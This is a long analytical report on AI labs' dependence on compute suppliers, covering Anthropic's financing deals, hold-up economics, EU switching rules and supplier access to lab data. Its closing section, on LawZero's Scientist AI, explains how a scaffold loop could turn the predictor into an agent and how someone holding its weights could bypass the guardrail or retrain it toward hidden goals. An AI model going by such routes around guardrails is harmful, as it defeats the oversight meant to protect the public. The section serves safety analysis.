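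Until they converted, the notes also protected Amazon if Anthropic did badly. Amazon owes Anthropic money under some of their commercial agreements. If the notes had reached maturity unconverted, Amazon could have recovered the loan by withholding those payments, a right known as set-off. Amazon had no reason to ask for repayment when the notes were worth more than twenty times their face value. But if Anthropic had collapsed, Amazon could have kept cash it already held, while other lenders might have had to wait for their money.

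In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more later. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon bought at a valuation of $350 billion, when other investors had offered to invest at more than $800 billion. At the higher valuation, the same $5 billion would have bought fewer than half as many shares. In return, Anthropic secured up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, including future generations of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*.

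Anthropic can draw the later money in steps of $5 billion as it reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon, so Amazon's investment grows with its business from Anthropic. The first $5 billion arrived within weeks, as part of the Series H funding round. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and one of the round's leaders, disclosed that large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of that round, including Amazon's $5 billion. Adding the April promise to the round's total therefore counts that $5 billion twice.

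Anthropic can still draw up to $15 billion from Amazon. Amazon will now get shares for each payment, but any amount that would take it over its ownership limit will remain an interest-free note. Unconverted notes could therefore build up again, as the earlier $6.2 billion did.

In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year, and pay any shortfall. It can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

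### Google's money and the revenue targets

Google signed its main financing agreement with Anthropic in March 2026, the same month as a large cloud contract. It bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets, while according to Zinner the targets apply to the $20 billion that Google had yet to pay.

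The targets are based on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses them, Google can defer the money tied to them. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets. Access to the money also depends on conditions under certain compute agreements with other companies, so a problem with another supplier could affect Anthropic's funding from Google.

Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public, and it bought the full amount. This reduced the funding it had promised from $20 billion to $10 billion. Zinner points out that Anthropic mainly gained certainty, because it received cash immediately in place of funding that Google might have deferred. Similarly, AMD paid $2.5 billion at the closing, which counts towards the $5 billion it had promised to invest as Anthropic deployed its chips.

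The October filing put Anthropic's minimum spending with Google at about $114.5 billion through July 2033. A week later, after further amendments to the contract, the figure was $121.3 billion. Anthropic must make up any shortfall here too.

Google and Amazon struck very similar bargains in 2026. By the circular-spending formula, Amazon recovers its whole April investment at a gross margin of about 23% on the minimum spending. Google's break-even margin is nearly the same:

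30 / 121.3 ≈ 25%

These figures assume that Anthropic eventually draws all the money and spends only the minimum. They leave out timing and competing demand for the servers. Even so, neither company needs an exceptional margin to recover its money while keeping the shares.

Anthropic has also agreed to buy more capacity based on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. Delivery would run from 2028 to 2031, partly through other providers. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much capacity arrives, how it is deployed and what it costs. It leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments.

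### How Broadcom's notes work

Broadcom rents out chips and offers to lend Anthropic part of the rent. Its commitment of up to $42 billion would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay for TPU capacity over five years, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Rijo sets out the note agreement, which took effect on 31 March 2026. It works like this:

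1. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom under a separate contract and owes a fee each quarter.
2. Anthropic can cover some of that fee by giving Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. Broadcom never hands over cash, and Anthropic can't use the notes for salaries, research or another supplier's chips.
3. Each note carries interest of 9% a year. If Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", the rate is 13%.
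4. Anthropic doesn't pay this interest in cash either. Every quarter the interest joins the principal, and the next quarter's interest applies to the larger sum.
5. Anthropic eventually has to repay the accumulated debt, unless the note converts into Anthropic shares.

The fourth step makes the debt grow quickly. Five years contain twenty quarters, so a note for $1 billion that stays outstanding for that long would grow to:

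at 9%: 1 × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

at 13%: 1 × (1 + 0.13/4)²⁰ ≈ $1.90 billion

A breach would add about $335 million to the cost of each $1 billion. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion in equal amounts at the end of each quarter of a five-year lease, all at 9%, it would owe about $52 billion at the end of the lease, when the chips would be five years old.

Anthropic also gave Broadcom security by putting cash into a restricted account in April 2026, and it may have to add more. Certain missed payments or other failures could make a large part of the lease due immediately. The same failures could stop Anthropic from using the notes to pay it, so the credit may be unavailable when Anthropic most needs it. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's dual role as hardware supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing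 power.

In October Broadcom brought in outside lenders. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company, set up for this one transaction, that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom provides "residual value support", which means it backs the value of the equipment up to the amount of the first-lien loans, those with the first claim on the new company's assets. Broadcom therefore keeps much of the risk that used AI chips will be worth little, even though the lenders supply the cash.

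Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its public offering, and it may never need many. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Adding the $117 billion from the share sale brings the total to almost $249 billion, which leaves Anthropic little reason to borrow at 9%. The notes look more like insurance against a bad year, although some clauses limit them after a default.

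Broadcom also needs the arrangement to go well. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, compared with about 4% for Google's parent, Alphabet, and 1.5% for Amazon. Anthropic should become the largest customer of Broadcom's custom chip business in 2027. Pressing Anthropic too hard would endanger Broadcom's sales, a debt it is owed, and the resale value of equipment it has promised to support.

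### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote except where the law requires one. These Class N shares, which the other suppliers that bought in November also hold, have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public. If a supplier sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes, so the supplier can sell them at the price of voting shares.

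A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters but no claim on profits. Class A shareholders together hold the other 49.9%. If a supplier bought Class A shares on the stock market, the founders could still outvote it on these matters, even if every other investor sided with it.

This general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its own class of shares, although one of those seats needs a further approval. Anthropic set up the Trust to help the company balance its public mission against its investors' interests, and intends its trustees to have no financial stake in the outcome. The existing trustees choose new ones. One of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

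The Trust has a board majority, but Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. Employees get a special class of share that votes on a few matters, and a holder who leaves for a competitor loses it. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like an ordinary body for good governance than one that would enforce AI safety. That is a serious criticism of the Trust as a check on the founders, but it matters less for the suppliers, who have no vote in a dispute between the Trust and the founders and employees.

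A supplier without votes can still gain influence by contract, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. Anthropic's share classes prevent a supplier from voting out the directors, but they don't affect a supplier's right to collect a minimum payment or defer an investment. Zinner makes the same distinction and adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

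### Several suppliers, and $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic's best protection against contractual pressure from a supplier is its ability to use others. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that Anthropic can direct work to different hardware based on price and performance. OpenAI did not have this option during the years when only Microsoft could supply its computing power.

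The minimum payments weaken this defence. If Anthropic moves work from AWS to Google because Google is cheaper, it saves nothing at AWS once its spending there falls to the minimum, and it pays for capacity it doesn't use. The threat to leave is therefore credible for new orders but much less so for capacity that Anthropic has already promised to buy. Two of the suppliers also overlap, because Broadcom's lease and Google's later capacity both depend on TPUs. Switching to a different chip also adds the cost of adapting software.

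By the November amendment, Anthropic had signed contracts for $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of roughly $17 billion a quarter. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion in minimum payments, which Sean calculates at roughly $34 billion a year. Microsoft's share is at least $44.9 billion, due by mid-2033.

Zinner warns against treating the total of Anthropic's disclosed amounts as money it must pay, because some of the agreements allow an early exit. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, for Nvidia-based capacity. At full delivery this would cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the average yearly minimum for all three clouds together. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel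 on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is then free to leave, but it could also lose a very large amount of capacity in three months if SpaceXAI cancels.

Anthropic can pay its commitments for now. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and its cash after the share sale is about three and a half times that amount. Compute and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from roughly 200% a year earlier.

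A long fall in demand would be harder on Anthropic, because the minimum payments would continue while the suppliers' promised money became less certain. Google could defer its remaining $10 billion if revenue missed the targets, and Amazon's $15 billion would not arrive until Anthropic reached its capacity milestones. A default would restrict the Broadcom notes. All of this funding is easiest to get while the business is growing. The cash from the public offering protects Anthropic better, since no supplier can withhold it.

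### Sales through the suppliers' marketplaces

Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces, such as Amazon's Bedrock, brought in about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue. In 2023 the share was 11%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and sales channels, and Anthropic also names all three as competitors.

The share may now be falling. It was about 44% for the first nine months of 2026. Combining the two figures with Anthropic's revenue gives a marketplace share of roughly 40% for the third quarter alone, though one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

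A provider could raise its marketplace fees, promote a rival model or list new Claude versions late. Anthropic would not lose the whole 48% in such a dispute, because the figure covers several marketplaces. Anthropic also has its own contracts with customers and tries to build direct relationships with those who buy through the clouds. Some of these customers would probably follow it elsewhere. But a company that buys all its software through one cloud account might choose another model, as OpenAI found when it couldn't sell its main models through AWS.

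Amazon's shareholding gives it a reason to be careful about raising the prices it charges Anthropic. If it raised them enough to collect 10% more than the average yearly minimum, it would gain $1.1 billion a year, but a 0.5% fall in the value of its $238.7 billion stake would cancel a year of that gain. A supplier with a small stake has less reason to hold back, and even a large stake doesn't discourage every kind of pressure. Amazon could, for example, push Anthropic towards Trainium chips without lowering the value of its shares.

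### What Anthropic blacked out

The published contracts leave out many of the numbers needed to judge how much leverage each supplier has. According to Rijo, the redacted terms include the price of each chip pod (a group of linked chips), the revenue targets behind Google's funding, the units of capacity behind Amazon's milestones and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares. US rules allow a company to withhold information that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

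Non-voting shares also reduce what Anthropic has to disclose. A prospectus lists major shareholders and dealings with related parties, but it uses voting securities to define who belongs in either group. Cape Fear Advisors noted that those sections therefore leave out the suppliers, even though their deals are the largest in the document.

The conversion prices matter most for Broadcom, because they determine how much of Anthropic it could own if the notes were ever used and converted. For Google and Amazon, the undisclosed targets determine when $25 billion of promised money becomes available. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets, which is reassuring, but investors can't tell by how much without knowing the targets.

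## How does buying compute from one supplier create dependence?

Before a lab signs a contract, it can make cloud providers compete for its business. Once it has adapted its software and plans to one provider, switching is slow and expensive, so that provider can demand a higher price or other concessions. Economists call this hold-up. It can happen even if the lab chose the best offer in a competitive market and the provider owns none of its shares.

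### Hold-up and resource dependence

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to illustrate the problem. A printer installs a press for a publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the rent to just above $3,500, and the printer still does better by accepting than by switching customers. The $2,000 difference is an "appropriable quasi-rent", meaning earnings that depend on one partner, who can therefore take them. Before installing the press, the printer could have refused such a rent without losing anything.

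The printer can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that can't find another press quickly will lose a lot of money, so the printer can demand more than $5,500, perhaps by alleging breakdowns that are hard to disprove in court. An AI lab is in the newspaper's position. Klein and colleagues point out that even a clearly enforceable contract may not protect the buyer, because production can stop during the lawsuit. They also observe that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait longer, generally don't. By the same reasoning, a lab racing to release a product is more exposed than one that can delay its research by a few months.

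Dependence can arise without a monopoly, because many firms may compete for the original contract but few can replace the winner once the customer has adapted to it. Klein and colleagues credit the economist Oliver Williamson, who called this "ex post small numbers opportunism" in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975). The term "hold-up" became common later. Klein (1988) used it in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* for what the 1978 paper had described as the appropriation of quasi-rents.

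Organisation theorists reached a similar conclusion by studying power. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) examined how outside constraints affect organisations, an approach now known as resource dependence theory. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) traces the theory's central idea to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A has power over B if A controls something that B values and can't get elsewhere. AcaWiki's page on *The External Control of Organizations* lists determinants of dependence, including how important the resource is, how concentrated its ownership is and who decides how to allocate it. All three make labs dependent on compute suppliers, because labs can't work without compute, five companies own most of it, and those companies choose whom to serve in a shortage.

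The theory also suggests that a supplier may want something other than money. If leaving would cost a lab $100 million, the lab may agree to use the supplier's new chip or launch on its platform first, because either concession would cost less than moving. A nonprofit concerned mainly with its independence should probably worry more about such requests than about higher prices.

Pfeffer and Salancik described several ways for a firm to manage dependence, and Davis and Cobb rank them by how much they limit the firm's freedom. Keeping alternative suppliers limits it least, followed by alliances and minority investments, then a board seat for the supplier, and finally a merger. A compute-for-equity deal is therefore already fairly constraining. Davis and Cobb caution that much of the early evidence compared whole industries and may not apply well to individual firms, but the point that alternative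 suppliers reduce dependence doesn't rely on that evidence.

### The size of the leverage

A supplier's leverage is the most it could add to the lab's bill before the lab would do better to leave:

leverage = *A* + *P* + *D* − *C*

Here *A* is the cost of the best alternative, *P* the cost of porting (adapting the lab's software and moving its data), *D* the cost of delay and *C* the present price. Suppose a lab pays $200 million a year for compute, would pay $240 million elsewhere and would need $60 million to port. Before counting delay, its supplier's leverage is

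240 + 60 − 200 = $100 million

The supplier could raise the price by half, to just under $300 million, and the lab would still lose money by leaving.

Only $60 million of this $100 million comes from the lab having adapted to its supplier. The other $40 million is the gap between the current price and the next best offer, so a generous discount gives the supplier more leverage. Ending a discount at renewal is ordinary pricing rather than hold-up, but the lab has to pay the extra money either way.

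Now suppose the move would also delay the lab's work by four months, and each month of delay costs $10 million in lost revenue and staff time. Leverage rises to $140 million. A lab whose code already runs on two suppliers' chips might spend only $10 million on testing and tuning, and lose two weeks.

| Lab's position ($ million) | Alternative | Porting | Delay | Present price | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
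| One supplier's chips, before delay | 240 | 60 | – | 200 | 100 |
| One supplier's chips, four months' delay | 240 | 60 | 40 | 200 | 140 |
| Two suppliers' chips, two weeks' delay | 240 | 10 | 5 | 200 | 55 |

If supporting a second chip costs $15 million a year in engineering and reduces the lab's exposure by $85 million, it is worthwhile if the lab sees more than about an 18% chance (15/85) that its supplier would otherwise take the full amount. Klein and colleagues describe the same kind of expense in publishing, where fear of hold-up can lead a publisher to keep standby presses it wouldn't otherwise need.

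A lab that plans further ahead can spread the one-time cost of porting over more years. Over three years, leaving would cost 3 × $40 million + $60 million = $180 million, not counting delay. That is $60 million a year, compared with $100 million for a lab planning only one year ahead. A lab with long-term funding can therefore credibly refuse a smaller price increase than a lab funded one year at a time, as many nonprofits are.

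### Contracts that make leaving expensive

Committed spend adds a cost that the formula leaves out. If the lab in the example still owes its supplier a minimum of $200 million for the year, leaving would cost 240 + 60 + 200 − 200 = $300 million, not counting the cost of delay. The same contract may fix the price, which protects the lab from a sudden increase. The supplier's leverage then comes from whatever the contract leaves open, such as delivery dates or technical support, and from the terms of renewal.

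The FTC staff suggest that labs may accept longer commitments when investment and compute come as a package, and that a lab may have to stay with a provider to receive the provider's later investments. The staff don't estimate the size of these possible effects.

An exclusive deal prevents a lab from using any other supplier, as when Microsoft was OpenAI's only permitted supplier. The lab can remain dependent after the exclusivity ends, because if it has never worked with another cloud, it has no experience or working software there.

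### Chips, software and data

Moving to another cloud is harder if the lab also has to change chips. A lab that uses Amazon's Trainium chips has to give them up when it leaves AWS. The FTC staff cite a press report that adopting Trainium could make it harder for Anthropic to lease its own data centres, since Amazon doesn't supply the hardware to other companies' facilities. Google's TPUs used to come with the same restriction, but Anthropic now leases some TPU capacity from Broadcom.

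Each type of chip needs its own software to turn a model's calculations into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's CUDA works only with Nvidia chips, and Amazon's Neuron works only with Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. A lab that changes chips has to rewrite its chip-specific code, then check that its models still run correctly and fast enough.

CUDA ties a lab to Nvidia more than to any one cloud. Because many clouds rent out Nvidia chips, a lab can move between them without rewriting its CUDA code. A provider that designs its own chips therefore has a reason beyond cost savings to get labs to use them. At least one provider saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major developer did not train only on a competitor's chips.

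Data transfer is a smaller problem. Cloud providers often charge an egress fee when customers move data out. At an assumed five cents per gigabyte, moving ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes) would cost $500,000, less than 1% of the porting cost in the example. The fee matters more to a lab that regularly moves data between two clouds.

OpenAI's move to Azure gives some idea of how long porting takes. Microsoft announced in July 2019 that OpenAI would port its services to Azure. In December 2020, 17 months later, an OpenAI employee changed the public code for GPT-2, an older language model, and labelled the change "move to azure". The FTC staff infer from this that the migration was still under way.

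One label on old code is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how much work remained. OpenAI also kept operating during the move and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in those months, so multiplying 17 months by the full monthly cost of delay would exaggerate the damage. But OpenAI had Microsoft's help and a strong reason to finish, and a lab leaving against its supplier's wishes might have neither.

### Scarcity and the overhang of late 2026

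A shortage of compute increases the supplier's leverage even if the lab's software would run anywhere, because compute from another supplier costs more and the lab may have to wait for it. In the example, a six-month wait for servers would add $60 million if the lab could not keep using its old ones.

Providers also prefer customers who commit for longer. In 2023 one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs in short bursts but "can't commit to long term deals". A lab in that position could sign a long contract or go without the GPUs. The shortage thus pushed labs into the commitments that later made leaving expensive.

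The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in November 2026. In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) reported that Anthropic was handing back chips it had rented from SpaceX, which cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by more than a quarter. Parekh expected curbs on Chinese companies' access to AI chips to free up more capacity for American labs.

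Some labs now have more compute than they need. In December, The Information reported, citing brokers, that some start-ups had committed to too many servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). In a summary of that reporting, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, Faisal (2026) writes that one well-known start-up was reselling capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Such labs had signed long contracts to secure scarce chips and had to keep paying between training runs.

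Cheaper servers help a lab that can switch suppliers, but a lab with years left on a contract signed during the shortage gains little because it still owes the old price. The evidence covers only a few weeks and mainly concerns Nvidia chips, so planning around a lasting surplus would be risky. But the evidence is a good reason not to accept 2023 terms in a new contract.

### Using several suppliers

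The largest labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have reduced their dependence by spreading their work across several suppliers' chips. They can afford engineers for each system, and their orders are large enough to interest several suppliers.

A smaller lab can get some of the same protection by using Nvidia chips on more than one cloud. Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave rent out the same Nvidia hardware as the large providers, so the lab can keep most of its chip-specific code if it moves. It would still depend on Nvidia and might miss the savings of a cloud provider's own chips. A second supplier also doesn't help much if the lab has never tested its software there. The lab needs to run real work on both clouds from time to time to get a reliable estimate of the porting cost.

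### The European Union's rules on switching

The European Union's Data Act (EUR-Lex) aims to make it cheaper to leave a cloud provider. It gives customers the right to start a switch with at most two months' notice. The old provider must then help them complete it within 30 days, or within seven months if it can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge only its direct costs for the switch, and nothing from that date. A customer that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay for data transfers, but only at cost.

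The Act removes the smallest item in the example and leaves most of the rest. A provider of servers must take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results elsewhere, but it doesn't have to develop new technology or hand over trade secrets, so the lab still has to rewrite its chip-specific code. The ban on charges also doesn't apply to a service if the provider built most of its main features for one customer and doesn't sell it widely. A supercomputer like the one Microsoft built for OpenAI might well be exempt. The Act protects customers in the EU, so a lab in California or Montreal couldn't rely on it.

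Committed spend is the biggest uncertainty. On its explanatory page *switching charge*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, treats compensation for early termination as separate from switching charges. In *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early at all, or can only demand that the provider transfer their data. For a lab with years of minimum payments ahead, this question matters far more than the egress fee.

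Proposed amendments may settle part of the question in the providers' favour, because the compromise text that Greenberg Traurig analysed would expressly permit proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. The ban on switching charges should therefore take effect before any of these changes become law.

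### What the supplier stands to lose

The formula gives the highest price increase a lab would tolerate, but a supplier that demands that much may lose the customer. Suppose the supplier in the example could rent the same servers to others for $150 million. It would accept any price above $150 million rather than let the lab leave, and the lab would accept any price below $300 million. If they agreed on the midpoint, the price would be $225 million, $25 million more than the lab pays now.

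Market conditions can change that result a lot:

- In a shortage, the supplier might quickly find another customer at $200 million. The range narrows to $200–300 million, and an even split gives $250 million.
- In a glut, the supplier might get only $120 million for the servers, while the lab could find others for $190 million plus $60 million of porting. The range becomes $120–250 million, and an even split gives $185 million, less than the lab pays now.

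Gulati and Sytch (2007), drawing on Emerson, distinguish joint dependence, the sum of what two partners need from each other, from dependence asymmetry, the difference between those needs. In the original example, the lab would lose $100 million by leaving and the supplier would lose $50 million, so joint dependence is $150 million and the asymmetry is $50 million in the supplier's favour. High joint dependence gives both partners a reason to continue the relationship, while the asymmetry shows which of them has more to lose if it breaks down.

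An anchor customer, whose orders justify building a data centre or developing a chip, can do a supplier much more damage than this by leaving. The supplier may have borrowed money for the building, and would also lose the customer's future orders. Klein and colleagues regard the threat to withdraw future business as a major protection against hold-up, because no court is needed to enforce it. The threat is strongest when the customer is growing and weakest near the end of the relationship.

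Anchor customers bring suppliers benefits beyond the rent they pay. One provider reported internally that its association with a partner lab had attracted other customers. A participant in at least one partnership estimated that designing chips together had improved the chips' performance for the price. A supplier that mistreated such a partner would risk losing these benefits as well as the revenue.

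Small labs have much less of this protection. If a nonprofit rents $5 million of servers a year from a large cloud provider and the contract ends, the provider can rent the servers to someone else with little effect on its business, while the nonprofit may lose months of research. The nonprofit can make itself more valuable to the provider by testing a new chip and publishing the results, but then it has to adapt its software to that chip, which makes it harder to leave.

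## What can a compute supplier learn about a lab?

A supplier can learn a great deal about a lab's business and technology through rights in the contract, staff of the two companies working together, and hosting. When it hosts the lab's work, the supplier's systems record how much computing the lab uses and usually store its weights. The best public evidence is still the FTC staff study, but it is redacted, so a finding about "at least one" provider may not apply to the other partnerships.

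### What the contract lets a supplier see

At least one provider could see how many customers its partner lab's own API had, along with another figure that the FTC redacted. It also tracked revenue trends weekly. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. A provider already knows what a lab earns through the provider's marketplace because it handles the billing, but figures on direct sales cover customers it might otherwise never see, including some who use another cloud. Large investors in private companies often get financial reports too, but most of them don't sell a competing product.

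Access to technology was more common. More than one of the three partnerships gave the provider some of the lab's core technology, sometimes with a right to test or commercialise it, as Microsoft's licence from OpenAI did. The documents mention model specifications, development methods and the processes for testing and deploying models. Early in one partnership, the provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the possible areas of collaboration. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text or other data. The provider may have learned less than it hoped to when it wrote that list.

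Labs also have to share their plans, since a supplier can't build a data centre for a customer without knowing what the customer will need. One provider described its partnership internally as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure. It expected the work to improve its chips, networks and data centres, and so help it beat a competitor whose name is redacted. A small nonprofit would reveal much less this way, because its orders would hardly affect a large provider's plans.

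### What engineers pass on

A lab's employees know much that written specifications leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run. In at least one partnership, employees placed with the other company could spend most of their time there, and one company in the FTC study called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. Another document described wanting senior engineers and data scientists to work with the partner on faster inference, model training and new model designs.

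A supplier can also learn about a lab through ordinary meetings. One company told the agency that product and business staff from the two partners might meet to exchange suggestions and give updates on one partner's performance and financial condition. The names are redacted here as well. A provider wrote in an internal document that if it waited for its own models to mature, it might miss the chance to develop the necessary technology, while a partnership would teach it the "art" of refining such models more quickly.

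A lab can't take back what a supplier's engineers have learned, even if it ends a licence or cancels a password. How much this matters depends on the lab's plans for its research. A nonprofit that publishes its methods loses little if the engineers learn them early, unless it withholds some methods for safety reasons.

### What hosting reveals

A provider has to measure usage in order to charge for it, and those records are informative on their own. The size of a training run follows roughly from

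operations ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the software achieves 40% of that. The run then takes

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ operations

The provider can estimate the scale of a lab's new model. It also knows when training stopped, which suggests when the lab might release the model. File sizes help the provider estimate the number of weights. If each weight takes two bytes, a 140-gigabyte file suggests a model with about 70 billion weights. None of this reveals the training data or the training method.

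A provider that runs a marketplace for models learns what customers want. At least one provider compared how often customers used its own models with how often they used other companies' models, and based business decisions on the results. Labs can be exposed in this way even without an investment deal. Microsoft offered nearly 1,700 models in its Azure catalogue in 2024, most of them from companies outside the partnerships that the FTC studied.

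A model's answers are also valuable, because another developer can train on them and copy some of the model's abilities without seeing its weights. At least one provider had access to its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The provider wrote that this could speed up its development and help it judge the value of high-quality data. A different provider was interested in getting its partner's data directly. At least one lab also sought training data from its provider's products.

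A lab's model weights are the most sensitive thing a supplier hosts. A licence gives the supplier the right to use them, but even without one it may be able to copy them, because they are stored on its disks and loaded onto its chips.

### When the supplier also builds models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models that may compete with their partners' models. One provider noted that its partner lab "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. Another saw its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and one company in the study described a risk that providers would end up "cloning" their partners' research. The FTC staff describe what a provider could do with what it learned, such as developing its own version of a type of model that sells well. They don't report that any provider misused this information, and they leave open how large an advantage it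 gives.

Contracts normally include a confidentiality clause, which restricts who may see the lab's information and for what purpose. The clause is hard to enforce because a lab can rarely prove that a competitor's improved training method came from the lab's documents. Some technology contracts also contain a residuals clause, which lets the recipient's employees use confidential information they remember.

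A provider can keep the staff who serve the lab apart from the staff who build the provider's own models. This protects documents and passwords well, but it works less well when an engineer changes teams. A lab should ask for evidence of the separation instead of taking the provider's word for it.

Customer data policies are the other common safeguard. They usually restrict what a cloud provider may do with the files customers store and the prompts they send. They are less likely to cover usage records, which the provider needs for billing and capacity planning.

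### Why a predictor's weights need more protection

A leak would mainly threaten the business of most labs, but for LawZero it could also undo the safety design. LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could only compute probabilities.

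Other software can supply what is missing. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user might turn the system into an agent, deliberately or by accident:

1. A program repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal.
2. The program carries out those actions.
3. It adds new observations to the next question, which can give the combined system some awareness of its own situation.

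The predictor's weights don't have to change. The 2025 paper proposes using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but it stresses that technical measures can't deal with this risk without laws and treaties.

LawZero's guardrail, which blocks dangerous answers, is in the Scaffold, the software around the predictor. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a LawZero paper, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing that number, the Scaffold has the predictor estimate how likely harm would be if the user saw it, and how likely if the user got no answer. If the first estimate is too far above the second, the Scaffold withholds the number. Someone who holds the weights can run the predictor without the Scaffold and see the 55%.

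Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the test precisely. They measure risk in log-odds, where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *H* is a harmful event, *Q* the predictor's estimate and *α* a threshold chosen by the designers, the Scaffold withholds an answer when

logit *Q*(*H*, if released) − logit *Q*(*H*, if withheld) ≥ *α*

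In the toxin example, LawZero puts the risk after release at 30%. If the risk without an answer is 1%, the difference is −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, so any threshold below 3.75 would block the answer.

The main safety theorem in the 2026 paper also depends on the guardrail. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. A predictor counts as dangerous only if it would add too much risk while running behind the guardrail, so the theorem gives no assurance once someone removes the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

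Anyone with the weights could also continue training the model. Under LawZero's design, the predictor is never rewarded for the consequences of its answers, because such rewards could teach it to influence events instead of forecasting them. A supplier with both the weights and records of how users reacted could reward the answers that kept customers coming back. The model might then acquire the kind of hidden goals that LawZero tried to keep out.

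Large cloud providers already have capable agents, so they would have little reason to build one from a stolen predictor unless it forecast much better than their own models. A dishonest employee or an outside hacker might have fewer alternatives. Ordinary chatbots have a similar weakness, since further training can make them stop refusing dangerous requests. A predictor has even less to remove because, as LawZero acknowledges, it can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about that principle.

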